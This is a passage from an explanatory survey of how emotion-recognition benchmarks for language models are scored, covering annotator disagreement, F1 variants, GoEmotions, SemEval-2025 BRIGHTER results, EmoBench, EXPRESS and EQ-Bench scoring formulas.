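**Missing answers can look like disagreement.** The third Hemingway annotator labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages. Annotators could choose "no emotion", so a blank didn't mean that she saw none. When Ohman and Koufakou counted her blanks as "no", her macro-F1 with each of the other two was about 0.08. On the 184 passages alone, it was 0.39 with one and 0.38 with the other. These higher figures don't isolate the effect of the blanks, because the other two annotators also agreed more with each other on those passages (0.49, compared with 0.38 overall).

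Once a benchmark combines the answers, such differences can disappear. Öhman and colleagues give three cases:

| Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Nature of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion | One person saw a second emotion, and another saw none |
| Fear | Fear | Anticipation | One person read the passage differently |
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | Blank | One person gave no answer |

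If the blank counts as a "no", fear gets two votes out of three in every case, and anticipation gets one. If it counts as missing, fear gets two out of two in the last case, and anticipation gets one out of two.

Answers outside the list of emotions cause a similar problem. For one Hemingway passage, an annotator chose anticipation and fear, while another left the main field empty and wrote "pessimism" in the space for other emotions. The two readings are close, but the standard comparison counts them as a disagreement.

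**Annotators can disagree about whether an emotion is present or about how strong it is.** Öhman and colleagues measured the two separately using BRIGHTER's ratings. For presence, they used a score that is 0 when all annotators give the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.22 for anger and 0.46 for fear. For intensity, they compared only annotators who had marked the emotion as present, and only where at least three had done so. These annotators typically differed by a third to half a point on a scale from 1 to 3, with little variation between emotions.

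So emotions differ mostly in whether people notice them at all. However, an emotion that almost never occurs will have many unanimous zeros, which lower its presence score. Anger might therefore look clearer than fear partly because it was rarer in these texts.

A French study found a similar contrast with a different kind of rating. Noblet (2025), in *Annotation et modélisation des émotions dans un corpus textuel*, had six people label comments on new products for qualities such as usefulness and pleasantness. Alpha was 0.28 to 0.51 for whether a comment mentioned a quality, but among the annotations that recorded one, it was 0.80 to 0.93 for whether the opinion was positive or negative.

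These results come from existing records, so they show patterns of disagreement but don't establish the causes. For example, Öhman and colleagues can't rule out that choosing anger made an annotator think of disgust next. Three annotators and one novel are also weak evidence about readers in general.

### Telling disagreement from error

Some disagreement arises because annotators misread words, click the wrong box or answer at random to get paid. Buechel and Hahn noticed that far too many EmoBank ratings were 1 for valence, arousal and dominance at once, which would describe someone extremely miserable, calm and powerless. They suspected cheating and removed these ratings, about 10 percent of the total, accepting that they might lose a few honest ones. Mohammad mixed questions with known answers into the NRC survey and discarded the answers of anyone who got more than a fifth of those questions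 wrong.

Even careful annotators who pass these checks can misunderstand a text. This is a particular risk in *GoEmotions* (2020), where all the raters were native English speakers from India and may have missed some of the jokes and references on Reddit. Three people rated each comment, and two more joined if no two of the first three shared a label. At least two raters shared a label on 94 percent of the comments, but at least three did so on only 31 percent, so many of the labels depend on just two people.

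*Context Unlocks Emotions* (2023) proposes using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find doubtful labels in emotion datasets. One of its examples from GoEmotions is "I'm not crying, you're crying", with the competing labels annoyance, sadness, grief and embarrassment. People usually write this as a joke when something has moved them, so annoyance looks like a mistake, but grief doesn't fit well either. A model's objection to a label is one more opinion about the text, so a list of objections doesn't establish how many labels are wrong. To estimate the error rate, an audit would need a random sample of comments and several new annotators who know Reddit and can see the whole conversation. It should count a label as wrong only if they still reject it after considering why someone might have chosen it.

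A label can also look wrong because two projects set different thresholds for applying it. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one model to imitate the labels of several datasets and applied it to 2,765 BRIGHTER texts. The model marked 71 percent of the texts as fearful when it followed BRIGHTER's labels and 8 percent when it followed those of GoEmotions. Yet it ranked the texts by fear in nearly the same order both times, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An auditor used to one dataset would find hundreds of "errors" in the other, even though both sets of annotators may have followed their instructions.

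### The highest score a model can reach

Random variation in the reference answers limits how well any model can score. Even a model that predicted exactly how a million people would rate each text on average would miss some of the reference answers, because those come from only a few people. The highest expected correlation is the square root of the reference answers' reliability. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, gives the example of a reliability of 0.8, which limits the correlation to 0.89.

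A typical person would score lower than this ideal model, because a person's ratings include individual deviations that the model's don't. The table shows rough estimates for EmoBank, calculated from the alphas above, assuming five ratings per sentence.

| Scale | Alpha for individuals | Reliability of the average of five | Highest correlation a model could expect | Correlation for one more person |
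|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Arousal | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Dominance | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

Agreement between individuals is therefore not a ceiling for models, and James warns against treating it as one. A model can do better than a typical person just by learning what people tend to say. Lyngbaek and colleagues tested a simple method that places sentences along a line from negative to positive. Its rank correlation with EmoBank's average valence ratings was 0.71, well above the estimate for one additional annotator but below the limit.

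Buechel and Hahn used people's valence-arousal-dominance ratings of the 2007 news headlines to predict each headline's scores for the six basic emotions. For joy, their predictions correlated at 0.78 with the average scores, compared with 0.60 for the human annotators. For surprise, the correlation was only 0.17, compared with 0.36 for the annotators.

Studies of other tasks found similar results. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge scored 168 images. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the average of the four people's scores, while each person's scores had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers text-labelling tasks from 14 papers. Language models had an average alpha of 0.33 with the human coders, compared with 0.20 for crowd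 workers. Here, the models also agreed with individual coders more closely than the crowd workers did.

None of this shows that a model understands emotions better than people do, since it also gains points by copying the annotators' shared mistakes.

Disagreement among annotators also limits how well a model can score on yes-or-no labels. If 55 percent of all possible annotators would see fear in a text, and a benchmark takes the majority vote of five of them, the reference answer will be "no fear" about 41 percent of the time. Across many such texts, a model that always predicted the majority view of the whole population would be right only about 59 percent of the time. If a model scored far higher, it would most likely have been trained on the answers or have learned the habits of those particular annotators.

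## Scoring emotion labels

A model's prediction of whether a text expresses a given emotion has four possible outcomes: a hit (the model correctly predicts the emotion), a false alarm (it predicts the emotion when it is absent), a miss (it fails to predict the emotion when it is present) or a correct negative (it correctly predicts that the emotion is absent). Accuracy, the share of texts on which the model is right, is misleading for rare emotions, as is raw agreement between annotators. If five texts out of 100 express fear, a model that never predicts fear is 95% accurate. The usual measures therefore ignore correct negatives.

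### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the model's yeses that are right, or hits ÷ (hits + false alarms). Recall is the share of texts with the emotion that get a yes, or hits ÷ (hits + misses). A model can easily do well on just one of these. If it marks all 100 texts as fearful, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.05.

The F1 score combines the two:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

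F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. The model that marks everything as fearful gets an F1 of about 0.10, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.53.

Suppose a model labels 100 texts for joy and fear. Joy is in 50 of them, and the model finds 45 of those but also wrongly labels five other texts as joy. Fear is in five, and the model finds one of those but also wrongly labels one other text as fear.

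| Emotion | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fear | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Both, counted together | 46 | 6 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the separate emotions, here 0.59. Micro-F1 is a single F1 score calculated from the total hits, false alarms and misses in the last row, here 0.86.

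Macro-F1 measures how well the model does on a typical emotion from the list. Micro-F1 measures how well it does on a typical label, and since 50 of the 55 labels are joy, it mostly reflects performance on joy. A company counting happy reviews could reasonably go by the micro-F1 of 0.86. A helpline looking for frightened callers would need the row for fear, because even the macro-F1 of 0.59 doesn't show that the model misses four frightened people out of five.

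Macro-F1 can depend on very few texts because it gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones. If the model identified one more of the fearful texts, macro-F1 would rise from 0.59 to 0.70, but micro-F1 would rise only from 0.86 to 0.87. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested models on ten datasets with four emotions each. One dataset contained several hundred Facebook posts, only one of which expressed fear, so a single post could determine a quarter of the macro-F1 score.

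There are also two ways to calculate macro-F1. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, which averages the F1 scores of all the emotions. Some people instead average precision and recall across emotions, then compute one F1 from the two averages. For the original GoEmotions results, the usual method gives 0.46 and the other gives 0.49.

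For each text, the Jaccard score is the number of labels that appear in both the model's answer and the reference answer, divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference answer is "anger, fear", a model that answers only "anger" scores 1/2, one that answers "anger, fear, sadness" scores 2/3, and one that answers "joy" scores 0. The average over all texts measures how close the model's labels are to the reference labels for a typical text.

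The Jaccard score is undefined when a text has no emotion labels and the model correctly predicts none, because the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. In the example above, suppose that no text has both emotions and that the six false alarms fall on six different texts with neither. The model then correctly leaves 39 texts blank. The average Jaccard score is 0.85 if each of these counts as 1, 0.46 if each counts as 0, and 0.75 if we leave them out. A Jaccard score is hard to interpret unless the paper states its rule for such texts.

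### GoEmotions: a long list and a large neutral class

GoEmotions, a 2020 dataset, contains 58,009 short Reddit comments, and its labels are 27 emotions plus "neutral". Raters could choose several emotions per comment, but 83 percent of the comments ended up with just one. Agreement among the raters was fairly low. The dataset is still in use. In April 2026, *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* reported tests in which GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose from its full list of labels.

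*GoEmotions* discarded every label that only one rater had chosen, and then every comment left without a label. This removed about 7 percent of the comments, so the standard test set lacks many of the most ambiguous ones. *GoEmotions* then fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, by training it further on the dataset's examples. The fine-tuned model reached a macro-F1 of 0.46.

The score is lower than those on shorter lists largely because this list includes anger, annoyance and disapproval as separate emotions. If the reference answer is "anger" and the model answers "annoyance", that counts as a miss for anger and a false positive for annoyance, the same penalty as if it had answered "joy".

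When the team merged the 27 emotions into Ekman's six, macro-F1 rose to 0.64. With only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral, it was 0.69. Anger, annoyance and disapproval had F1 scores of 0.47, 0.34 and 0.39 separately, and 0.57 when merged into one anger group. The scores rose because the model had fewer distinctions to make, not because it had become better at reading comments. Merging also removed tiny categories such as grief, on which the model had scored 0.

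"Neutral" makes up 26 percent of the labels. Raters chose it when a comment expressed no emotion, but the instructions also told them to choose it when they weren't certain of any. A model may therefore lose points for correctly detecting a faint emotion.

The neutral class affects micro-F1 more than macro-F1. Macro-F1 gives each of the 28 labels equal weight, and leaving neutral out changes BERT's score by only about 0.01. In micro-F1, neutral counts for about a quarter of the labels. A model that answered "neutral" to every comment would have a micro-F1 of roughly 0.3 and a macro-F1 of about 0.02.

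Some language models predict "neutral" too rarely. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) describes a test in which a model with no training on the task had to predict a customer's next emotion in a service chat. The right answer was "neutral" 50.1 percent of the time, but the model tended to predict some other emotion. Its accuracy was 21 percent in Dutch and 16 percent in English, lower than if it had always answered "neutral". The scores are low partly because predicting an emotion before the customer has written anything is harder than labelling a finished text.

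Most comments have one label, so a model's score also depends on how many labels it gives. *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that a system that always picks only the most likely emotion has an advantage on such data, because it gives the right number of labels almost every time. A system that decides on each emotion separately can give three labels or none. Even if it scores lower than the one-label system, it may still be the better choice for texts with mixed feelings.

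With so many labels, an average doesn't show which ones improved. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) compared two versions of a model on GoEmotions, one with extra training in following instructions. The extra training raised the F1 for gratitude from 16 to 78 points (out of 100) and for love from 31 to 76, but lowered the scores for some other emotions. Gratitude is easy to improve on because people who express it usually write "thanks". The higher average is little help to someone who needs a model to detect disappointment.

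### SemEval-2025 and BRIGHTER: the same texts, different tests

The largest recent competition on emotion labels was Track A of SemEval-2025 Task 11, which used BRIGHTER's data and added a few languages. Researchers still use the data. For example, *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes texts in 11 languages from it.

Competitors received short texts in 28 languages and had to say which of up to six emotions most people would attribute to the speaker. They could train their systems on labelled examples (2,768 in English) and try them on a small development set. Each team could submit up to three sets of answers for the test texts, and only the last counted. The official measure was macro-F1.

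Two teams, Pai and NYCU-NLP, shared the best English score, 0.823. Pai also came first in 19 other languages. According to Muhammad and colleagues, its system combined the answers of five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The team fine-tuned two of the five, used a program to try different prompts, and trained further models to weigh the answers against each other.

In the BRIGHTER paper, Muhammad and colleagues ran a few-shot test of five language models on the same English test texts, also scored with macro-F1. Each model saw only eight solved examples in the prompt. The scores were 0.43 for Dolly-v2-12B, 0.56 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.57 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, 0.58 for Mixtral-8x7B and 0.66 for Llama-3.3-70B.

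The table shows the best result of each kind for eight of the languages. All the scores date from 2025.

| Language | Source of the texts | Best competition score (team) | Best few-shot score (model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Written for the dataset | 0.926 (JNLP) | 0.80 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Russian | Social media | 0.901 (Heimerdinger) | 0.77 (DeepSeek-R1-70B) |
| English | Social media | 0.823 (Pai, NYCU-NLP) | 0.66 (Llama-3.3-70B) |
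| German | Social media | 0.740 (Pai) | 0.59 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Mozambican Portuguese | News, social media | 0.548 (Pai) | 0.40 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Yoruba | News | 0.461 (Pai) | 0.27 (DeepSeek-R1-70B) |
| Swahili | News, social media | 0.386 (Empaths) | 0.33 (DeepSeek-R1-70B) |
| Emakhuwa | News, social media | 0.325 (Unibuc) | 0.20 (Qwen2.5-72B) |

The competition scores come from whole systems, built by people who had thousands of labelled examples and weeks to adjust their methods. They are also the best scores from a track that included 87 teams with published descriptions. The few-shot scores come from single models that answered a standard prompt. The two columns therefore don't measure progress or show that Pai's models understand English emotions better than Llama does.

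Training on the labels probably explains much of the gap. As a baseline, the organisers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, on the English training texts. It scored 0.708, higher than Llama-3.3-70B, which had seen only eight examples and scored 0.66. A small model can evidently compensate for its size by learning how a particular group of annotators uses labels such as "fear".

This knowledge also seems to carry over between languages. In the competition's Track C, teams couldn't use training data in the test language. The team Deepwave trained a version of Google's Gemma 2 on the other languages and scored 0.797 in English, close to the 0.823 of the teams that had English examples. The knowledge may carry over because all the datasets share the same instructions and nearly the same rule for turning ratings into labels.

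The BRIGHTER paper also reports a score above 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B in English. The scoring appears to give credit if any of the model's eight most likely answers was right. Eight answers to a yes-or-no question will usually include both yes and no, so this score isn't comparable with the others either.

The spread across languages, from 0.926 to 0.325, also has several causes. The Hindi texts are sentences that people wrote to express an emotion, and nearly 80 percent of those in the test set have just one label. Emotions are harder to identify in the Yoruba news reports. The lists of emotions also differ slightly. The English data have no disgust label because too few texts expressed it, so the English macro-F1 averages five emotions, while most of the others average six.

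Emakhuwa, a language of northern Mozambique, allows a closer comparison because its texts were translated from the Mozambican Portuguese ones and checked by speakers. The best score was 0.548 in Portuguese and 0.325 in Emakhuwa. This difference of 0.22 must come mostly from how little Emakhuwa the models know, or from what the translation lost. But even the Portuguese score is well below the English one, so roughly half of the gap between English and Emakhuwa has other causes, such as the type of text or the quality of the labels.

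### Results for current models

In the most thorough recent comparison, from November 2026, Piccolo and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on ten social media datasets in five languages. They gave the model no examples in the prompt (a zero-shot test) and switched off its reasoning mode. For comparison, they fine-tuned an encoder, a small model that sorts texts into categories but doesn't generate text, on each dataset's training data in turn.

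On average, GPT-6 Luna and the fine-tuned encoder scored almost the same, with macro-F1 scores of 0.706 and 0.717. Given the uncertainty, the encoder's real advantage could be as large as 0.04 or as small as zero. The differences were much larger on individual datasets. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.854 to the encoder's 0.712 on the German part of BRIGHTER, but 0.563 to the encoder's 0.778 on GoEmotions.

Training data may explain the reversal, since the encoder was trained on 24,802 texts for GoEmotions and only 1,388 for German. Piccolo and colleagues found that fine-tuning tended to do better on larger datasets, but they caution that ten datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from other factors. Another result suggests that GoEmotions labels follow conventions that a model can't infer. Qwen3.5-2B, a tiny model, scored 13 points below GPT-6 Luna on average but slightly above it on GoEmotions,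 at 0.588.

None of these scores is comparable to the older ones. Piccolo and colleagues kept only joy, sadness, anger and fear, and removed every text with more than one of them. The next table shows how much the score on GoEmotions depends on such choices. The figure for RoBERTa is from *Emo Pillars* (2025), which describes a version of RoBERTa with extra training on emotions.

| Labels to choose from | Model | Date | F1 |
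|---|---|---|---|
| 27 emotions and neutral | BERT, fine-tuned | May 2020 | 0.46 |
| 27 emotions and neutral | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | April 2025 | 0.55 |
| Six emotion groups and neutral | BERT, fine-tuned | May 2020 | 0.64 |
| Four emotions, exactly one per text | Multilingual encoder, fine-tuned | November 2026 | 0.778 |
| Four emotions, exactly one per text | GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | November 2026 | 0.563 |

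The model in the second row was trained on GoEmotions and had to choose from 28 labels, while GPT-6 Luna, in the last row, had no training on the dataset and chose from four. Their similar scores therefore don't show that emotion recognition barely changed between 2025 and 2026.

Label scores may also be a weak way to tell the leading models apart. *AttuneBench* (2026), a conversation-based test, evaluated models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on several main measures. Only the F1 score for emotions failed to reliably distinguish the models. A lead of a point or two on such a measure is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another.

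### Multiple-choice questions

A test can avoid the problem of close categories by offering only a few options. In EmoBench's section on understanding emotions, the model picks what a person feels and then the cause, and it scores a point only if both answers are right. The section on applying this understanding needs only one answer per question.

The measure is accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right. When every question has one right answer and the model always picks exactly one answer, each mistake is both a miss for the right answer and a false alarm for the chosen one, so micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy.

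Sabour and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 got 59.75 percent of the English understanding questions right and 75.5 percent of the application questions. GPT-3.5 got 33.1 and 61.4 percent. They concluded that models are much worse at understanding emotions than at acting on them, though they acknowledged that the gap was partly due to the understanding questions having two parts, both of which must be right. Random guessing gets about 2.6 percent of the understanding questions right and 24 percent of the application questions. If GPT-4 had answered each part correctly 77 percent of the time, independently of the other, it would have got both right about 60 percent of the time. On that assumption, it was no worse at understanding emotions than at choosing an action.

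People did better than the models on both parts, though GPT-4 came close to the human average on the application questions. Only 12 people took each part in each language, and each answered 30 questions. The models tested are now several generations old, but *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) still uses the test's format, both to train models and to test them.

The answer options make scoring simple, but they also make the task easier. In the scenario about Susan's tears, the choices for her mother's feeling are relief, nervousness, anger and delight. A model doesn't have to choose between nervousness, worry and alarm, because only nervousness is listed. It can also work by elimination. Sabour and colleagues found that when models wrote out their reasoning, they mostly went through the options one by one instead of following the events. In most practical uses, a chatbot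 isn't given a list of emotions that is sure to include the right one.

### Words that people chose for themselves

In EXPRESS, a benchmark that Shu and colleagues built from Reddit posts, the model has to fill in a hidden emotion word without a list of options. For example, one person had won a film role without any acting experience and feared that the director would find out, and the hidden word was "afraid". Across the dataset, people used 251 different emotion words.

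With so many possible answers, an exact match is a harsh test. If the writer was "furious" and the model answers "angry", it has understood most of what there is to understand. Shu and colleagues therefore look up both words in EmoLex, a word list that links English words to Plutchik's eight basic emotions and to positive and negative sentiment. Each word becomes a row of ten ones and zeros, and the researchers score the model in three ways:

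- **Exact word.** The model's word has to be the same as the writer's.
- **Same row.** The two words must have identical entries in all ten places. "Angry" and "furious" do, so "angry" earns full credit.
- **F1 over the entries.** A similar row earns partial credit. Suppose the writer's word is linked to anger, disgust and negative sentiment, and the model's word only to anger and negative sentiment. The model fails on the first two measures but has found two of the three links without a false alarm.

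GPT-4o, the best of the instruction-following models in this 2025 study, matched the exact word 31 percent of the time and the row 39 percent of the time. Its F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.32 for random rows. Across the 14 models, accepting words with the same row raised accuracy by only about six points. By this definition, most of the wrong answers therefore weren't synonyms, but many overlapped with the right answer.

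Shu and colleagues list answering "angry" instead of "furious" among the models' common errors, because the weaker word loses some of the intensity. The scoring method still gives that answer full marks for the row, since EmoLex records only whether a word is linked to an emotion, not how strongly.

The exact-word score also rewards skill at guessing missing words. RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters and was trained to fill in missing words, matched the hidden word 32 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o. People on Reddit tend to write "happy", "scared", "sad" and "tired", while the larger models tended to predict "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "grateful". A model can lose points for choosing a different word from the writer's, even when it has interpreted the situation correctly.

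To find out how bad the wrong answers were, Shu and colleagues took 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word was in a different row from the writer's. Three experts on emotion compared the two words without knowing which was the writer's. A majority preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, and found both equally fitting for five. There was no majority for the other 22. All three experts made the same choice for only 36 percent of the posts.

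In a sample of only answers scored as wrong, experts liked the model's word about as much as the correct one. This doesn't show that the model was right about the writers' feelings, which the writers presumably knew better than the three experts did. The experts judged which word suited the text (perceived emotion), while the benchmark tests whether a model can identify what the writer felt (felt emotion). A model that scores 39 percent on EXPRESS may give plausible readings far more often than that, but this doesn't help much in finding out what a particular person felt.

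## Scoring emotion intensity

Benchmarks test intensity in two main ways. Some present a scene and have the model rate several emotions of one character. Others have the model rate the strength of each emotion in a large set of short texts. In practice, a model can score well on both kinds of test by detecting anger and guessing its strength, although either kind should separate such a model from one that can distinguish irritation from rage.

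### Ten points shared among four emotions

In SECEU, the 2023 test built from 40 short stories, a model divides ten points among four emotions. Wang and colleagues then measure how far its answer is from the students' average:

**distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²)**

Each d is the difference between the model's points and the students' average for one emotion. In the story about the model plane, the reference answer is 3.56 for expectant, 3.09 for excited, 1.78 for joyful and 1.57 for frustrated. A model that answers 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a distance of 0.76. If it answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, the distance is 3.89.

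Wang and colleagues average the distances over all the stories and convert the result to a scale like that of an IQ test. The average student gets 100, and each standard deviation closer to the reference answers adds 15 points. GPT-4 scored 117.

Because the points must add up to ten, they measure each emotion's share of the whole feeling, not its strength. A character who feels only annoyance gets ten points for it, whether the annoyance is slight or extreme. A model can raise a character's frustration score only by lowering the score for another emotion, even if it predicts that the character feels both strongly.

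### EQ-Bench and the problem with rescaling

Paech wanted to remove this restriction when he built EQ-Bench. A model rates each of the four emotions from 0 to 10, and the ratings can add up to anything. In version 1, however, the scoring program multiplied or divided the ratings so that they added up to ten after all. It then compared them with reference answers that also added up to ten:

**score = 10 − (sum of the four differences)**

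One item is an argument between Claudia, an idealist, and Robert, who wants her to be practical. The model rates how remorseful, indifferent, affectionate and annoyed one of them feels. Paech's published data include a reference answer of this older kind, with 2 for remorseful, 3 for indifferent, 0 for affectionate and 5 for annoyed.

Suppose a model answers 0, 5, 0 and 5. These ratings already add up to ten, so rescaling doesn't change them. The model is off by two points on remorseful and two on indifferent, so its score is 10 − 4 = 6.

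The rescaling brings back SECEU's problem because it removes differences in overall intensity. An answer of 1 for anger and 0 for the other three emotions describes someone faintly irritated, while 10 for anger and 0 for the rest describes someone in a rage. Rescaling turns both answers into 10, 0, 0, 0, so they get the same score. Likewise, four ratings of 1 and four ratings of 9 both become four ratings of 2.5. An answer of four zeros can't be rescaled, which may be why the prompt requires at least one rating above 0.

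Version 1 therefore tested whether a model got the proportions right. Its scores still separated the models of 2023, ranging from 9 out of 100 for Curie to just over 60 for GPT-4.

### Version 2: small differences count for less

Version 2 has 171 questions instead of 60 and compares the ratings with the reference answers without rescaling either. If the reference answer is 10, 0, 0, 0, the two angry answers above now score 3.3 and 10.

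For the argument between Robert and Claudia, the old reference answer was 2 for remorseful, 3 for indifferent, 0 for affectionate and 5 for annoyed. The new answer is 0, 6, 0 and 7. Rescaling can't account for the change, because remorseful fell from 2 to 0. At least for this item, the interpretation of the character changed along with the scale.

Paech also replaced the plain differences with a curve that reduces the penalty for small ones. In his scoring code, a difference of d points, if it is above 0 and no more than 5, gives a penalty of:

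**penalty = 6.5 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.2 × (d − 4)))**

If the difference is above 5, the penalty equals the difference. The program adds up the four penalties, multiplies the total by 0.7477 and subtracts the result from 10. The test score is the average of the question scores, rescaled to a maximum of 100.

| Difference from the reference | Penalty for one rating | Score if all four ratings are off by this much |
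|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5.00 | −4.9 |

The same answer of 0, 5, 0, 5 is now off by one point on "indifferent" and two on "annoyed". The penalties are 0.17 and 0.54, for a total of 0.71. Multiplying this by 0.7477 gives 0.53, which is subtracted from 10 for a score of 9.5 instead of 6.

Part of the increase comes from the new reference answer. The differences now add up to three points instead of four, so plain subtraction would give 7. The curve and the constant add the other 2.5 points.

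It makes sense to reduce small penalties because nobody can say whether a character's annoyance is really a 7 or a 6, particularly when one person wrote the reference answers. But the curve also makes strength matter less. A model that answers 0, 5, 0, 5 correctly identifies the two emotions that are present but gives both the same middling strength. If it did this for every item, it would be off by no more than two points whenever the reference was between 3 and 7, and would lose very little.

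Paech chose the constant of 0.7477 so that random answers would score 0 on average. Random whole numbers from 0 to 10 would average about −0.1 on the item about Robert and Claudia, which is close to that target. But a model could do better without reading the text. If it gave all four emotions a 3, it would score 4.2 on this item. Its average over the whole test would depend on the other reference answers, but could be well above 0. A score of 30 out of 100 therefore isn't necessarily evidence of any understanding. Publishing the score for the best fixed answer alongside the random one would show whether a model could reach 30 by giving the same answer to every item.

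Version 2 scores also depend on how the testing program handles answers it can't read, such as those with a missing rating. The original program leaves them out of the average, but fails any model with fewer than 83 percent readable answers. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program for running many benchmarks, scores unreadable answers as 0 and never fails a model. Paech approved this difference. A model with 150 readable answers that average 80 points and 21 unreadable ones would score 80 under the original rule and about 70 in the harness.

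### What became of the rating format

*Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) approves of the graded ratings but objects to how little they cover, because the test supplies the emotions and the model only has to estimate their strength. The model never has to reply to anyone, so it could rate Robert's annoyance perfectly and still make it worse when talking to him.

In EQ-Bench 3, the current version of the test, models take part in difficult roleplays and another language model judges them, according to the EQ-Bench website. In May 2025 the judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This version has no intensity ratings to compare with reference answers. In the roleplays, a model has to describe what it and the other people think and feel before it replies. In other scenarios, it analyses a transcript of people interacting.

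The judge scores each result on several criteria. It also compares two models' transcripts of the same scenario and decides which is better, and by how much, on qualities such as empathy, depth of insight and social skill. According to EQ-Bench, a program combines these comparisons into an Elo rating, a system from chess that rates players by their wins and losses against each other. The website also shows scores for traits such as warmth and moralising, but these don't affect the ranking.

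The change meets the objection that the old test never examined a model's behaviour, but it gives up an advantage. As Paech had pointed out, the earlier test needed no judge and so couldn't favour longer answers. EQ-Bench 3 replaces Paech's reference answers with the judge's preferences. An Elo rating is also meaningful only relative to the other models on the list. A rise from 62 to 84 on version 2 means that a model's ratings moved closer to Paech's, while a rise in Elo means only that a model won more of its comparisons.

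It is unclear whether current models have saturated version 2, meaning that they score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The website now lists the original test as "Legacy", but that doesn't show that they have, and there seem to be no public version 2 results for the leading models of late 2026. Testing them would take little effort, because the test has only 171 questions and a short program marks them.

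Version 2's scale is compressed at the top, so two strong models could differ noticeably in accuracy but get similar scores. A model that was off by two points on every rating would score 84, and one that was off by one point would score 95, a difference of only 11. Reducing the error from three points to two would raise the score by 29. Version 2 is therefore best at separating mediocre models from good ones.

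### Grading every emotion in a text

Tests of emotion intensity go back to SemEval-2007, which used news headlines. Later competitions used tweets. SemEval-2018 Task 1 had two versions of an intensity task for anger, fear, joy and sadness. In one, systems scored the strength of a given emotion in a tweet from 0 to 1. In the other, they chose one of four classes, from no emotion to high intensity.

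Each emotion had its own set of tweets, so researchers usually couldn't tell how emotions such as anger and sadness combined in the same tweet. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) describes this gap as common because most datasets don't rate several emotions in each text on one consistent scale.

Track B of SemEval-2025 Task 11 does so, using BRIGHTER's data and an additional Amharic dataset. For each text, a system rates up to six emotions from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The official measure, as in 2018, is the Pearson correlation (r), which runs from −1 to 1. It is high when the system's ratings are above their own average for the same texts as the reference ratings are above theirs:

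**r = Σ(x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) ÷ √(Σ(x − mean of x)² × Σ(y − mean of y)²)**

Here x is the reference rating for a text, y is the system's rating, and Σ means adding up over all the texts.

Correlation ignores the level and spread of the ratings. Suppose the reference ratings for anger in four customer messages are 0, 1, 1 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 3, and a model's ratings are 0, 3, 3 and 0. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model gave two mild complaints the highest possible rating. A company that used the model to send only its angriest customers to a manager would send both of these. The mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the model's ratings and the reference ratings, does measure this kind of mistake, and here it is 1.

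### How zeros inflate the correlation

Most texts don't express most emotions, so an intensity dataset can contain many zeros. A model can get a high correlation just by distinguishing zero from nonzero intensities. The table shows ten invented texts and two models that make very different mistakes.

| | Ratings for the ten texts | r | F1 for presence | MAE for strength, where the emotion is present |
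|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 | | | |
| Model A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0 |

Model A identifies exactly the four texts that express the emotion but rates them all 2, whether the emotion is mild or strong. Model B rates those four correctly but also assigns a weak emotion to three texts that express none. Both models' scores have the same correlation with the correct ratings, to two decimal places.

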